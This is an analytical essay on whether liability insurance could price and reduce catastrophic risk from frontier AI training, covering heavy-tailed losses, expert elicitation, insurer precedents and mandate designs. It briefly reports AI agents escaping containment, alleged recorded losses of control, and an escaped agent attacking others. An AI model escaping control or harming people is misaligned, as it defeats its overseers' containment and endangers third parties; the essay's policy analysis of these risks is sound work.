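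### Many claims from one cause

Insurance works best when customers' accidents are largely independent. AI accidents may be far from independent. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a defect in one model could cause losses at thousands of businesses on the same day. Exclusive liability is meant to reduce this accumulation risk.

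Accumulation can make an insurer's reserve inadequate without changing its expected loss. Suppose an insurer covers 100 businesses for up to $10 million each, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a full loss. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, a reserve of $50 million will cover the claims in all but about one year in 1,900. Now suppose all 100 businesses use the same model, and the only source of loss is a defect in it that has a 1% yearly chance of causing a full loss at every business. The expected loss is still $10 million, but in one year in 100 the insurer will owe $1 billion, which is $950 million more than its reserve. The insurer could not tell the two cases apart from the records of a single business.

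Covering several developers is not enough to solve this, because they use similar methods and a flaw in a common training technique could lead to accidents at more than one of them. Insurers also do not know how much AI risk they already hold, because most of it is in cyber and general liability policies that do not mention AI. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track this exposure across their policies and that reinsurers model how it accumulates. Several of the co-authors work for insurers and brokers, so they have a commercial interest in a larger market but also some knowledge of how little the industry has measured.

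The same group warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. The group says insurers could make such a slowdown worse by suddenly withdrawing cover. A liability policy might pay for the direct damage but very little of the lost output. Hurricane models cap the damage to a building at the building's value, but no similar cap applies to losses that spread from one business to its customers and suppliers.

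### A worked example with a heavy tail

Suppose an insurer somehow knows that a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a loss above $1 billion. It still has to decide how much rarer the larger losses are. A common assumption for disasters is that the probability falls as a power of the size. With the loss X and the amount x in billions of dollars, and x at least 1,

P(X > x) = 0.01 × x^(−a).

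When a is small, the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are only somewhat rarer than large ones. If a is 1, a loss above $10 billion is a tenth as likely as one above $1 billion.

Insurers sell cover for large risks in layers. To find the expected loss in a layer, add up the chance that the insurer will pay each successive dollar in it, which for the layer from u to v is

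∫ P(X > x) dx, from x = u to x = v.

For a = 1 and the layer from $1 billion to $2 billion, this comes to 0.01 × ln 2, or about $6.9 million a year. The table gives the results for three values of a.

| | a = 1.5 | a = 1 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $1 trillion | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
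| Expected loss, $1 billion to $2 billion | $5.9 million | $6.9 million | $7.7 million |
| Expected loss, $100 billion to $200 billion | $0.6 million | $6.9 million | $31 million |
| Expected loss, $1 billion to $1 trillion | $19 million | $69 million | $231 million |

An insurer that sells only the layer from $1 billion to $2 billion can price it tolerably well. If it assumes an expected loss of $7 million, it will be within about a fifth of the right figure for any of these values of a, and it can add a loading for uncertainty to cover the difference. For the layer from $100 billion to $200 billion, the highest estimate is about fifty times the lowest, and the total expected harm up to $1 trillion is uncertain by a factor of twelve. A competitive, accurate premium for the low layer therefore gives almost no information about how dangerous the developer is to everyone else.

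Losses would probably accumulate too slowly to give a precise estimate of a any time soon. If the true value were 1, an estimate from 25 losses above $1 billion would have a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 1.4, which covers most of the table. If each developer had one such loss per century, a single developer would take 2,500 years to produce 25, and ten developers would take 250. The example also assumes that the 1% annual chance of such a loss is known. If the true chance were 0.1% or 5%, every expected loss in the table, including the one for the low layer, would be wrong by the same factor.

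### Infinite averages and the dismal theorem

When a is 1 or less, the expected loss grows without limit as the insurer considers larger and larger disasters. At a = 1, every tenfold increase in the largest possible loss adds $23 million to the expected loss, which is $69 million if the largest possible loss is $1 trillion and $92 million if it is $10 trillion. Such a distribution has an infinite mean. The average of past losses never converges, because sooner or later a new loss is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

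Financial losses can't be infinite, since there is only so much to destroy. Suppose the largest possible loss is $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. The expected loss above the first $1 billion is then about $20 million, $115 million or $1 billion, depending on a. These estimates are all finite, but the highest is still about fifty times the lowest.

Economists have argued about a closely related problem in climate policy. Martin Weitzman of Harvard set out what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). It concerns how much people should give up today to provide one more unit of consumption in the future with certainty. If today's consumption is 1, a standard model gives the value of that unit as

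β × E(C^(−η)),

where C is future consumption, β discounts the future, and η measures how quickly an extra unit gains value as people become poorer. With η = 2, the unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1% of it. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up with 1% therefore adds as much to the value as the near-certainty that nothing changes. A 1 in 100 million chance of ending up with 0.01% adds the same amount again.

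The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite only if the probabilities of ruin shrink fast enough as outcomes get worse. Weitzman showed that they don't when people have to learn the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, because uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would. The expected value is then infinite, which, taken literally, means that people should sacrifice almost everything now to protect a future that will probably be fine.

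William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem needs two strong assumptions: the tail must be heavy enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. He doubted the second because people accept small risks of enormous disasters, such as asteroid strikes, without spending all they have to prevent them. Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), capped the value of the extra unit and found that a heavy tail then need not justify more spending than a light one. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange argued in 2014 that the value is infinite only for the first sliver of consumption that reaches the ruined future, and becomes finite once people there have something to live on.

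These replies refute the conclusion that society should spend without limit, but Weitzman did not hold that view. His more modest point, which the replies do not refute, was that once analysts cap the worst outcome, their answer depends heavily on where they set the cap. An insurer avoids this problem because its policy caps what it pays, but a government setting a corrective tax has to choose the cap itself. With a = 0.7, the tax would be $231 million if officials counted losses only up to $1 trillion, and more than four times as much if they counted losses up to $100 trillion.

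### Turning test scores into probabilities

Developers and outside testers already score models on what they can do, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use these scores in place of the loss data they lack. A score is not a probability of loss, but SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to convert scores into probabilities by asking experts.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of a scenario in which criminals attack a large American company. Experts estimated the chance of success for only one of the attack's six parts, making and installing malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. For each of five Cybench puzzles, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success using a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.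 The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these puzzles.

The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Seven people answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what was asked. The rest disagreed mainly about what solving the puzzles would show. One group thought that a model able to solve them would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that real malware involves many messy, connected problems that tidy puzzles don't test. For the second-hardest puzzle, the recorded final answers in the first group were 55%, 60% and 60%, while a member of the second group initially answered 35%.

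More testing of the same kind would not settle that argument, because both groups accepted the scores. The pilot study proposes experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a realistic task. An insurer could tolerate the spread if nothing else were uncertain, since a 65% chance of success would mean an expected loss about 1.6 times as large as a 40% chance. But a premium depends on estimates for all six parts of the attack, and the errors in those estimates multiply.

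The larger study by Murray and colleagues shows by how much. It covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states, and calculates the yearly loss from each as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

For ransomware attacks on small businesses carried out without AI, the central estimates were 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, for a total of $102 million a year. Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached then estimated how AI would change these figures in this scenario alone. They gave a best guess and a range for each figure, discussed their reasons, and answered again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had a language model answer as five imaginary experts.

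The table gives the simulated experts' answers for ransomware, assuming that the criminals had unrestricted access to the best AI of late 2025.

| | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group each year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
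| Total yearly loss, including ransoms | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

The last row is a range for the average yearly loss, and losses in individual years would vary further around that average. An insurer that relied on the range could defend a price of $9 million or $1.7 billion for the same risk. The range is this wide even for ransomware, a common crime with surveys, police reports and years of claims to draw on, none of which exist for a first-of-its-kind accident during training.

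The human experts disagreed more than the simulated ones, especially over quantities such as the number of attackers, and their differences grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Some gave wide ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, but others barely widened theirs. The simulated experts' probabilities were within about 6% of the human experts' on average, but their guesses for quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans expected AI to increase total losses much more, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The simulated answers are cheap to produce and agree more closely with one another, but that may only be because the same model played all five experts.

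The study found that AI reduced expected losses in two of the nine scenarios. This was partly because the simulated experts thought current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the figures they started from. Cutting off the upper end of a skewed range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that their method does not model that tail separately. Insurers should follow their advice not to use the exact numbers for decisions.

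The study also assumes that criminals can get past a model's safeguards, so it does not estimate the reduction in losses from better safeguards, which is the figure that matters most for a developer's incentives. The researchers suggest adding this estimate as another factor in the multiplication. If stronger safeguards halved the chance that a criminal got full use of the model, they would halve the part of the loss that AI adds. An insurer that knew this ratio could justify a percentage discount even if it did not know the total loss to within a factor of a hundred, though it would need the total to convert the discount into dollars.

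Both SaferAI studies deal with criminals and leave out accidents in which a model acts without anyone's instruction. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) covers a wider range of risks, using a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors list an AI system's hazardous features, trace the steps by which each could harm society, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. This makes it harder to overlook a route to disaster, but the probabilities still come from the assessors' judgement.

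### How insurers priced four earlier risks

Insurers have covered new dangers with little data before. Trout compares their record on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concludes that they priced "known unknowns", risks they recognised but could not measure precisely, fairly well, but failed with "unknown unknowns", which they had not considered at all. His figures support the claim about unknown unknowns better than the claim about known unknowns.

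Trout's main evidence on cyber insurance is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims. In 2017 the WannaCry attack caused $60 million in insured losses and the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion, yet the American industry's loss ratio was only 32.4%. Trout takes this as a sign of good pricing. But he also says that insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%, and that a ratio below 40% suggests they charged too much. The figure shows that cyber insurance was profitable. As he notes, insurers had also limited or excluded many catastrophic losses, so part of the profit came from not covering them.

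A profitable record is weak evidence about rare disasters. One 2023 estimate put the 1-in-250-year insured cyber loss in the United States at $30 billion, ten times the loss from NotPetya. If insurers had priced such a disaster as a 1-in-250-year event when it was really a 1-in-50-year event, they would have charged a fifth of what they should, but would still have had about a two-in-three chance of going twenty years without one.

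Cyber losses did jump in 2020 and 2021, when criminals took advantage of the move to remote work. Trout counts this as a failure to price pandemics. The jump was an unexpected effect of COVID-19, but the losses fell on cyber policies, and cyber insurers are supposed to price whatever makes cyberattacks more common. In other lines of insurance, the pandemic fits his distinction well. Life insurers had modeled epidemics and came through without great difficulty. Business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns, and some learned in court that their policies did not exclude pandemics as they had believed.

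Trout's best case is nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 reactor years (one reactor operating for one year is a reactor year). An official American report had estimated one in 20,000. According to Trout, a later review of actual accidents showed that the insurers had been closer to the truth. He calls the gap between the two estimates two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100, but the figures give a factor of 50. The premiums may also have reflected the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and any loading left in the calculation would make the insurers look more pessimistic than they were. Even so, they did better than the official experts. They also charged riskier sites more, and their surcharges matched regulators' safety assessments reasonably well. But they insured only a limited layer of losses, and the maximum cover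 they offer has not grown substantially since 1957, after inflation.

Terrorism is the clearest case of insurers failing to estimate a loss larger than any they had seen. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but American insurers barely reacted and usually still included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then cost them $32.5 billion, out of total damage of about $80 billion. Afterwards, O'Hare Airport in Chicago had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

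This makes it hard to say in advance which kind of risk an insurer faces. Terrorism looks like an unknown unknown mainly because insurers failed to price it. Life insurers knew the risk of pandemics well, while other insurers, sometimes in the same company, ignored it. In both cases, someone could have named the danger, but the people setting premiums did not trace it to their own policies. Insurers could easily make the same mistake with frontier AI. They have heard of AI-designed pathogens and escaped agents, but they may not have worked out which of their property, cyber and liability policies would have to pay.

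### Practising on imagined disasters

The American government makes insurers do this kind of tracing for terrorism. Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, which shares very large losses with private insurers, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year and requires insurers to estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The exercise has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI.

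An AI version would help most with accumulation. An insurer that had to add up its losses from a week-long failure of one widely used model would discover how many of its customers relied on that model. A regulator that collected these estimates could see whether many insurers were counting on the same reinsurers to pay. Neither would need to know how likely the failure was. The exercise could also alert insurers to dangers they had not considered, but only if the officials writing the scenarios had thought of them.

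Carpenter and colleagues also expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears, by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The terrorism exercise is not well suited to that, because insurers estimate the cost of an attack they assume has happened. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. The expected yearly loss is about $240 million if the yearly probability of that attack is 1 in 1,000, and about $24 million if it is 1 in 10,000. In an AI exercise, insurers could estimate probabilities too, and the organizers could publish how widely those estimates varied.

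## How a premium is set and whether it makes training safer

An insurer that charged only the expected loss would eventually fail, because it also has to pay its staff and hold enough money to survive a bad year. Its full premium has four parts:

P = E + X + cK + U.

E is the expected loss within the policy's limit, and X is the insurer's expenses. K is the capital the insurer holds against a large claim, and c is the yearly return its owners want on that capital beyond what it earns in safe investments. U is an extra charge for uncertainty about E. The part of the premium above E is called the loading.

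### From expected loss to a quoted price

After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few of them might cover a frontier developer for up to a few hundred million dollars, at about 6% to 10% of the limit a year. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. At typical cyber insurance rates of 0.05% to 0.5%, the same limit would cost $150,000 to $1.5 million, although rates for very large and complex customers can be ten times higher. The AI rates are rougher than prices from actual sales because the insurers were discussing a hypothetical legal requirement.

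The developer from the heavy-tail example, with a 1% yearly chance of causing a loss above $1 billion, illustrates how such a price might arise. A policy covering the first $300 million would pay out in full whenever such a loss occurred. The other figures in the table are assumptions, and the table leaves out smaller accidents.

| Part of the premium | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1% chance of paying $300 million | $3 million |
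| Expenses | Inspection, claims handling, broker's commission | $3 million |
| Cost of capital | 8% on $150 million | $12 million |
| Uncertainty | The chance of a loss might really be 2% | $3 million |
| Premium | 7% of the limit | $21 million |

Loading makes up 86% of this premium, and most of that loading is the cost of capital. An insurer covering a handful of developers with similar methods needs more capital for each dollar of cover than one with thousands of cyber customers, because of accumulation risk. If the developers' insurer held capital equal to the full $300 million limit, the premium would rise to $33 million, or 11% of the limit.

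Now suppose the developer halves the chance of an accident. The expected loss falls by $1.5 million. The insurer's expenses stay the same, and it still has to hold $150 million because an accident would cost it as much as before. Unless the insurer also reduces the uncertainty charge, the premium falls by only 7%, from $21 million to $19.5 million.

Loading leaves the $1.5 million saving intact but makes it hard to notice. If the insurer's owners wanted a 9% return on capital instead of 8%, the premium would go back up to $21 million. Insurance prices also move in cycles, falling when insurers compete for customers and rising when they become cautious. A developer comparing two years' bills might not be able to tell whether its safety work had saved any money.

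A regulator also could not work out the risk from the premium. If a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit were all expected loss, an accident that used up the whole limit would happen every 10 to 17 years, rather than once a century as in the table.

The limit weakens the incentive much more than the loading does. If losses can reach $1 trillion and a is 1 in the heavy-tail formula, this developer causes average harm of about $79 million a year. Halving the chance of an accident prevents almost $40 million of that harm, but reduces the premium by only $1.5 million.

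### How much training and how much care

Economists distinguish between how much of a risky activity someone does and how carefully they do it. A driver can have fewer accidents by driving fewer miles or by driving more carefully. Similarly, a developer can reduce risk by training fewer or smaller models, or by containing and monitoring each one better.

The effect of a premium depends on what the insurer measures. If the premium rises with computing power, large training runs become more expensive, but better containment does not lower the premium. A flat yearly premium affects only the decision to train at all, because further runs that year add nothing to it. To influence the number of runs, the insurer would have to charge for each one before it started.

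Trout argues, as Shavell does, that premiums can still discourage excessive activity when insurers can't observe care. This is right in principle, but the premiums are small compared with what developers spend. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024. A $30 million premium would be about 0.6% of that, hardly enough to make a developer cancel a run it wanted. The $21 million premium in the example is seven times the expected payout but only about a quarter of the average harm, so even a heavily loaded premium charges developers too little for training.

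### What an insurer could measure

For AI agents already in commercial use, Trout and colleagues recommend adjusting the premium to reflect a system's specifications and safeguards. They also propose a standard scoring schedule, like the one American insurers use to grade local fire protection. Nuclear insurance is a closer precedent for training. Nuclear engineers at American Nuclear Insurers inspect power plants and calculate an Engineering Rating Factor that raises or lowers each plant's premium.

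An insurer could adapt this approach to training with factors such as these.

| Feature of the run | What the insurer could check | What it would encourage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip and electricity records | Fewer or smaller runs | No reward for care |
| Capability results | Outside tests of hacking, biology and independent action | Less training of dangerous abilities | Results can change during a run |
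| Containment | Testers' attempts to get an agent out of its environment | Better barriers | A later model may find a way out that testers missed |
| Security | Simulated break-ins and controls on copying the model | Protection against theft | Little effect on accidents inside the laboratory |
| Incident record | Logs of escapes and near misses | Fewer incidents | Developers may stop looking for them |

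The insurer would multiply the standard expected loss by a number for each feature. If the standard figure were $3 million, a very large run might raise it by half and good containment might halve it, giving $2.25 million. Nobody has the accident data to calculate these multipliers, so the insurer would have to rely on tests and expert judgement. Computing power is the easiest feature to verify, but charging for it would mainly affect how much training developers do. To price the features that would encourage more care, the insurer would need inspectors inside the laboratory.

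A developer may also buy a yearly policy before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The insurer could instead price the training run in stages, with new tests and a new premium each time the model passed an agreed level of ability. The developer would then have to decide whether to pay more or stop training.

Basing premiums on a developer's incident record could easily backfire. Car insurers charge more after a crash, and serious crashes are hard to hide, but a developer can avoid recording near misses by not looking for them. An insurer that charged for every report would have penalised OpenAI for recording the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges it reported. The insurer would do better to charge for failures to report or for repeated mistakes.

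Insurers can also monitor a run, or make a particular safeguard a condition of cover, without working out an exact price. Cyber insurers, for example, often require customers to use multi-factor authentication. Such a requirement is easier to set than a discount because the insurer only has to judge whether the safeguard is worth having, not how much it reduces the expected loss. If insurance is compulsory, an insurer can stop a run by refusing to cover it, which gives the insurer much the same power as a licensing authority.

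Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but the volunteers also became about 30% safer. A car insurer can measure braking and speed directly, but it is less clear what measurements would show that a training run was becoming safer.

An insurer can discourage recklessness by refusing to cover losses from gross negligence, but this is a riskier tool because victims go uncompensated if the developer cannot pay either. A law could instead require the insurer to pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer.

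### When loss prevention outweighs moral hazard

All these tools have to compensate for the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. Trout sets this out in a simple model. If c₀ is the level of care without insurance, the level with insurance is

c₁ = c₀ − m + r,

where m is the care lost to moral hazard and r is the care added by the insurer's discounts, inspections and requirements. Insurance makes the activity safer when r is larger than m, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. He presents the model in diagrams without numbers, so it identifies what to measure but does not predict the result. Insurance can improve matters only if c₀ is too low to begin with.

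Trout expected the judgment-proof problem to be the main reason frontier developers take too little care, and was surprised to conclude that it was not the best target for insurance. He estimates that one company can buy no more than about $20 billion of cover from private insurers, and the largest developers could pay that much themselves. For the developer in the first example, with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, a $20 billion policy would raise the developer's expected cost from $50 million to only $70 million a year, while the expected cost to society is $1 billion a year.

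He therefore gives other reasons why developers may take too little care. Safety research is expensive for the developer that does it but also helps its rivals. A disaster at one developer would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's, yet each developer would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters. Insurers are not competing to build better models, and the law requires them to hold reserves against large losses, so they may give these risks more attention.

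In a survey Trout cites, 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should have higher priority. This supports his view that developers invest too little in safety, but it is not evidence that insurers would make them invest more.

Trout's argument about neglected risks suggests that m may be small. A developer that never thinks about a 1-in-1,000 accident can hardly become less careful after insuring against one. Trout cites an experiment in which moral hazard was weaker for very unlikely losses.

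The size of r is harder to predict. Trout expects insurers to work hardest at prevention when they have a few large customers and specialise in one industry. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million receive much more attention than smaller ones. Competition can discourage prevention, because a rival can win over a customer after the first insurer has paid to make that customer safer. A negligence rule may also discourage it, because an insurer can reduce its payouts by making the developer's conduct look reasonable in court, which may be cheaper than making training safer.

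### The objection from cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers had a similar opportunity and mostly failed to make their customers safer. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had poor data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Insurers also failed to anticipate the jump in ransomware claims and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

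Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were well protected. They relied on long questionnaires, which might cover whether a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Insurers that inspected more thoroughly risked losing customers to rivals. As a result, most premiums depended on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less for insurance.

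Insurers also did not know which safeguards worked best. Even their own claims records often left out which safeguards the victim had used, partly because the lawyers managing an investigation did not want to create evidence for a later lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would likewise help developers avoid liability without making their systems safer.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* similarly concludes that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods that would have let insurers reduce risk as well as price it.

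Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to solve these problems. Many now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud providers, instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for intruders. AI insurers could start with better methods because, unlike a nuclear reactor, a live AI system can be attacked cheaply by testers.

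This reply shows that insurers can learn, but it does not fully answer the objection. A frontier developer's training environment is much more private than a typical business's website or cloud account, so the developer would have to let the insurer's testers in. If several insurers competed for its business, it could choose the least intrusive one. Tests would also be better at measuring how easily an agent could escape than how much damage it would do afterwards.

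Trout recommends disclosure rules and liability without proof of fault, so that insurers invest in safety instead of lawyers. His example is workers' compensation, which from the 1910s made American employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery and working practices contributed to this decline, and insurers may have helped bring those about too. But insurers could learn from large numbers of factory injuries, whereas serious accidents during frontier training are very rare.

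The two sides agree on the need for more reporting. Schwarcz and Wolff praise a 2025 California law, S.B. 53, that requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, which may produce useful data for insurers. But the law limits penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the fine adds almost nothing to a developer's expected cost. The remaining disagreement is whether insurers would use better data to make training safer, and evidence from other industries can help answer that question.

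### Fuel tanks and factories

Underground fuel tanks can leak for years and contaminate water supplies. Some American states paid for the cleanup through government programmes, while others left it to private insurance. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* explains that such government programmes do not charge each customer according to its risk. The owner of an old, leak-prone tank therefore has little financial reason to replace it.

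In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009) used 14 years of data on individual facilities to compare different ways of paying for the cleanup of tank leaks. They found that switching from a state programme to private insurance reduced the frequency of costly leaks by more than 20%. In one state, that meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental damage. Leaks fell because financial incentives led owners to close or replace risky tanks before they leaked.

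This is good evidence that risk-based premiums can prevent accidents, but because the study compares private insurance with a subsidised government scheme, it does not show that insurance works better than leaving owners to pay for their own leaks. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) address that comparison more directly in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* They find that fines after a leak provide too little incentive because small firms can escape them through bankruptcy, and that firms ignore rules requiring them to manage the risk. Insurance can lead to the right level of care even when both fail.

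Trout counts the tank studies as evidence that insurance works for catastrophic pollution. But the savings come to only about $130,000 per leak avoided, and he defines a catastrophe as an accident costing more than $100 million. Tanks are also much easier to insure than training runs because there are many of them, insurers have plenty of leaks to study, and an owner can replace a bad tank with a better one.

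Evidence from China is less encouraging. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, studied pollution liability insurance, which parts of China adopted at different times. They compared changes at affected firms with changes at firms the policy had not yet reached. Firms put significantly less effort into treating water pollution after the insurance was introduced, as moral hazard would predict. The decline was smaller where officials supervised firms strictly, so insurance may work better alongside regulation than in place of it.

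*Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, by Cassidy, Wu and Zhang, found both effects in Shenzhen. The city required electroplating and circuit board manufacturers to buy insurance. The study compared their environmental violations with those of firms in other industries and those of firms in a neighbouring city without the requirement. Annual violations per firm fell by 0.48, or 72%, which implies a drop from about 0.67 to 0.19.

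Only about half the firms bought the insurance, and insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones. Cassidy and colleagues think moral hazard is a more likely explanation than riskier firms choosing to buy cover, though they call the evidence suggestive. Violations also fell at uninsured firms, perhaps because they expected a bad record to raise their future premiums. The requirement may also have made firms expect closer attention from officials, which would be hard to separate from the effect of future premiums.

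In Trout's terms, r was larger than m for the Shenzhen requirement as a whole and probably smaller than m in the Chen study. The fuel-tank and Shenzhen results suggest that premiums can improve behaviour when they depend on something the firm can change, such as a tank or a violation record. None of these studies involves a rare accident costing billions of dollars, so they cannot show how well an insurer would prevent one at a frontier developer.

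### Broad and narrow mandates

Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses using AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small accidents | Specified catastrophes |
| Required limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | No exclusions for threats such as biological weapons or infrastructure failure |
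| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |

Trout prefers the narrow mandate. Under the broad one, he expects insurers to compete for customers, exclude the worst risks and wait for claims data before investing much in prevention. The largest developers would use pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. Each developer would then pay premiums to its own subsidiary, and no independent insurer would have a reason to inspect its training. If the captive passed the risk on to an outside reinsurer, the reinsurer would do the checking.

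The narrow mandate would require cover that insurers are reluctant to sell. Trout expects that insurers would not offer limits much above $500 million, so a $2 billion requirement could stop frontier training unless the industry formed a mutual or the government organised a pool. If the quoted rates applied at that size, the policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout thinks major developers could afford this and suggests that smaller ones could carry less cover if they did less training.

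The effect on a large developer's incentives is small. The next table shows how much a developer would gain each year by halving the chance of an accident. The developer has $50 billion in assets, a 1% yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion, and the same heavy-tailed distribution of losses as before. The policies pay the first part of any loss, including a catastrophic one, and the developer pays the rest until its assets run out.

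| | No insurance | $100 million policy | $2 billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium reflects the improvement | $24.6 million | $24.6 million | $24.8 million |
| Premium does not change | $24.6 million | $24.1 million | $16.3 million |

The improvement would be worth almost $40 million to society if losses could reach $1 trillion. A $100 million policy hardly raises or lowers the developer's incentive to make it. A $2 billion policy adds only about $200,000 to that incentive if the premium perfectly reflects the developer's care, and cuts the incentive by a third if the insurer cannot observe care. A developer with $50 billion can already pay for a $2 billion accident, so the policy mostly replaces its own potential loss with a premium. Requiring the larger policy therefore takes better inspection just to avoid making the developer less careful.

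One way to avoid this moral hazard is to have the insurance pay only after the developer has lost all its own assets, which Trout says Weil would prefer. The developer would still have $50 billion at risk, and victims of the largest accidents could claim another $2 billion. However, the insurer would expect to pay only about $400,000 a year in this example, so it would have little financial reason to invest in inspections.

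The case for the narrow mandate is stronger if developers do not make these calculations. Without insurance, a developer that ignores the risk sees no benefit in halving it. With an accurately priced $2 billion policy, halving the risk would save the developer about $8.5 million a year in premiums. That would pay for a $5 million improvement to the barriers around its test computers, but not for the $200 million safety measure in the earlier example.

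An insurer could insist on the $200 million measure anyway, since it would not have to pay for it. But this would require that the insurer could resist pressure from the developer and that the developer could not buy cover elsewhere. A mutual owned by the developers would be less likely to insist, because its owners would have to pay for the measure.

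## What cover developers can buy now

In late 2026 a frontier developer could not buy the $2 billion catastrophe policy that Trout's narrow mandate would require. The German reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models, but it covers at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October. Developers also hold the policies that any large company buys. Some of these might pay for an AI accident, though insurers mostly priced them without considering that risk.

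### Ordinary policies and silent cover

Insurers wrote most business policies before AI caused serious losses, but *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, concludes that many of these policies should cover AI losses. The type of harm determines which policy applies.

| Policy | AI losses it might cover | Common gaps |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Accidental injury or property damage, defamation by a chatbot | Insurers may deny that an AI system's action was an accident |
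| Technology errors and omissions | A customer's financial loss when an AI service fails | Injury and property damage |
| Cyber | Data breaches, interrupted systems, fraud using faked identities | Injury and physical damage |
| Directors and officers | Shareholder lawsuits over poor oversight or misleading claims about AI | Injury and property damage |

An escaped agent does not fit neatly into any row. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* points out that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may count as a cyber event, a product failure and a professional error at once, so each insurer could argue that another should pay. Liability policies also commonly exclude injury that the customer "expected or intended". An insurer might argue that a company with 80 recorded losses of control should have expected another, even though a developer never intends its agent to attack a stranger. Courts tend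 to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour.

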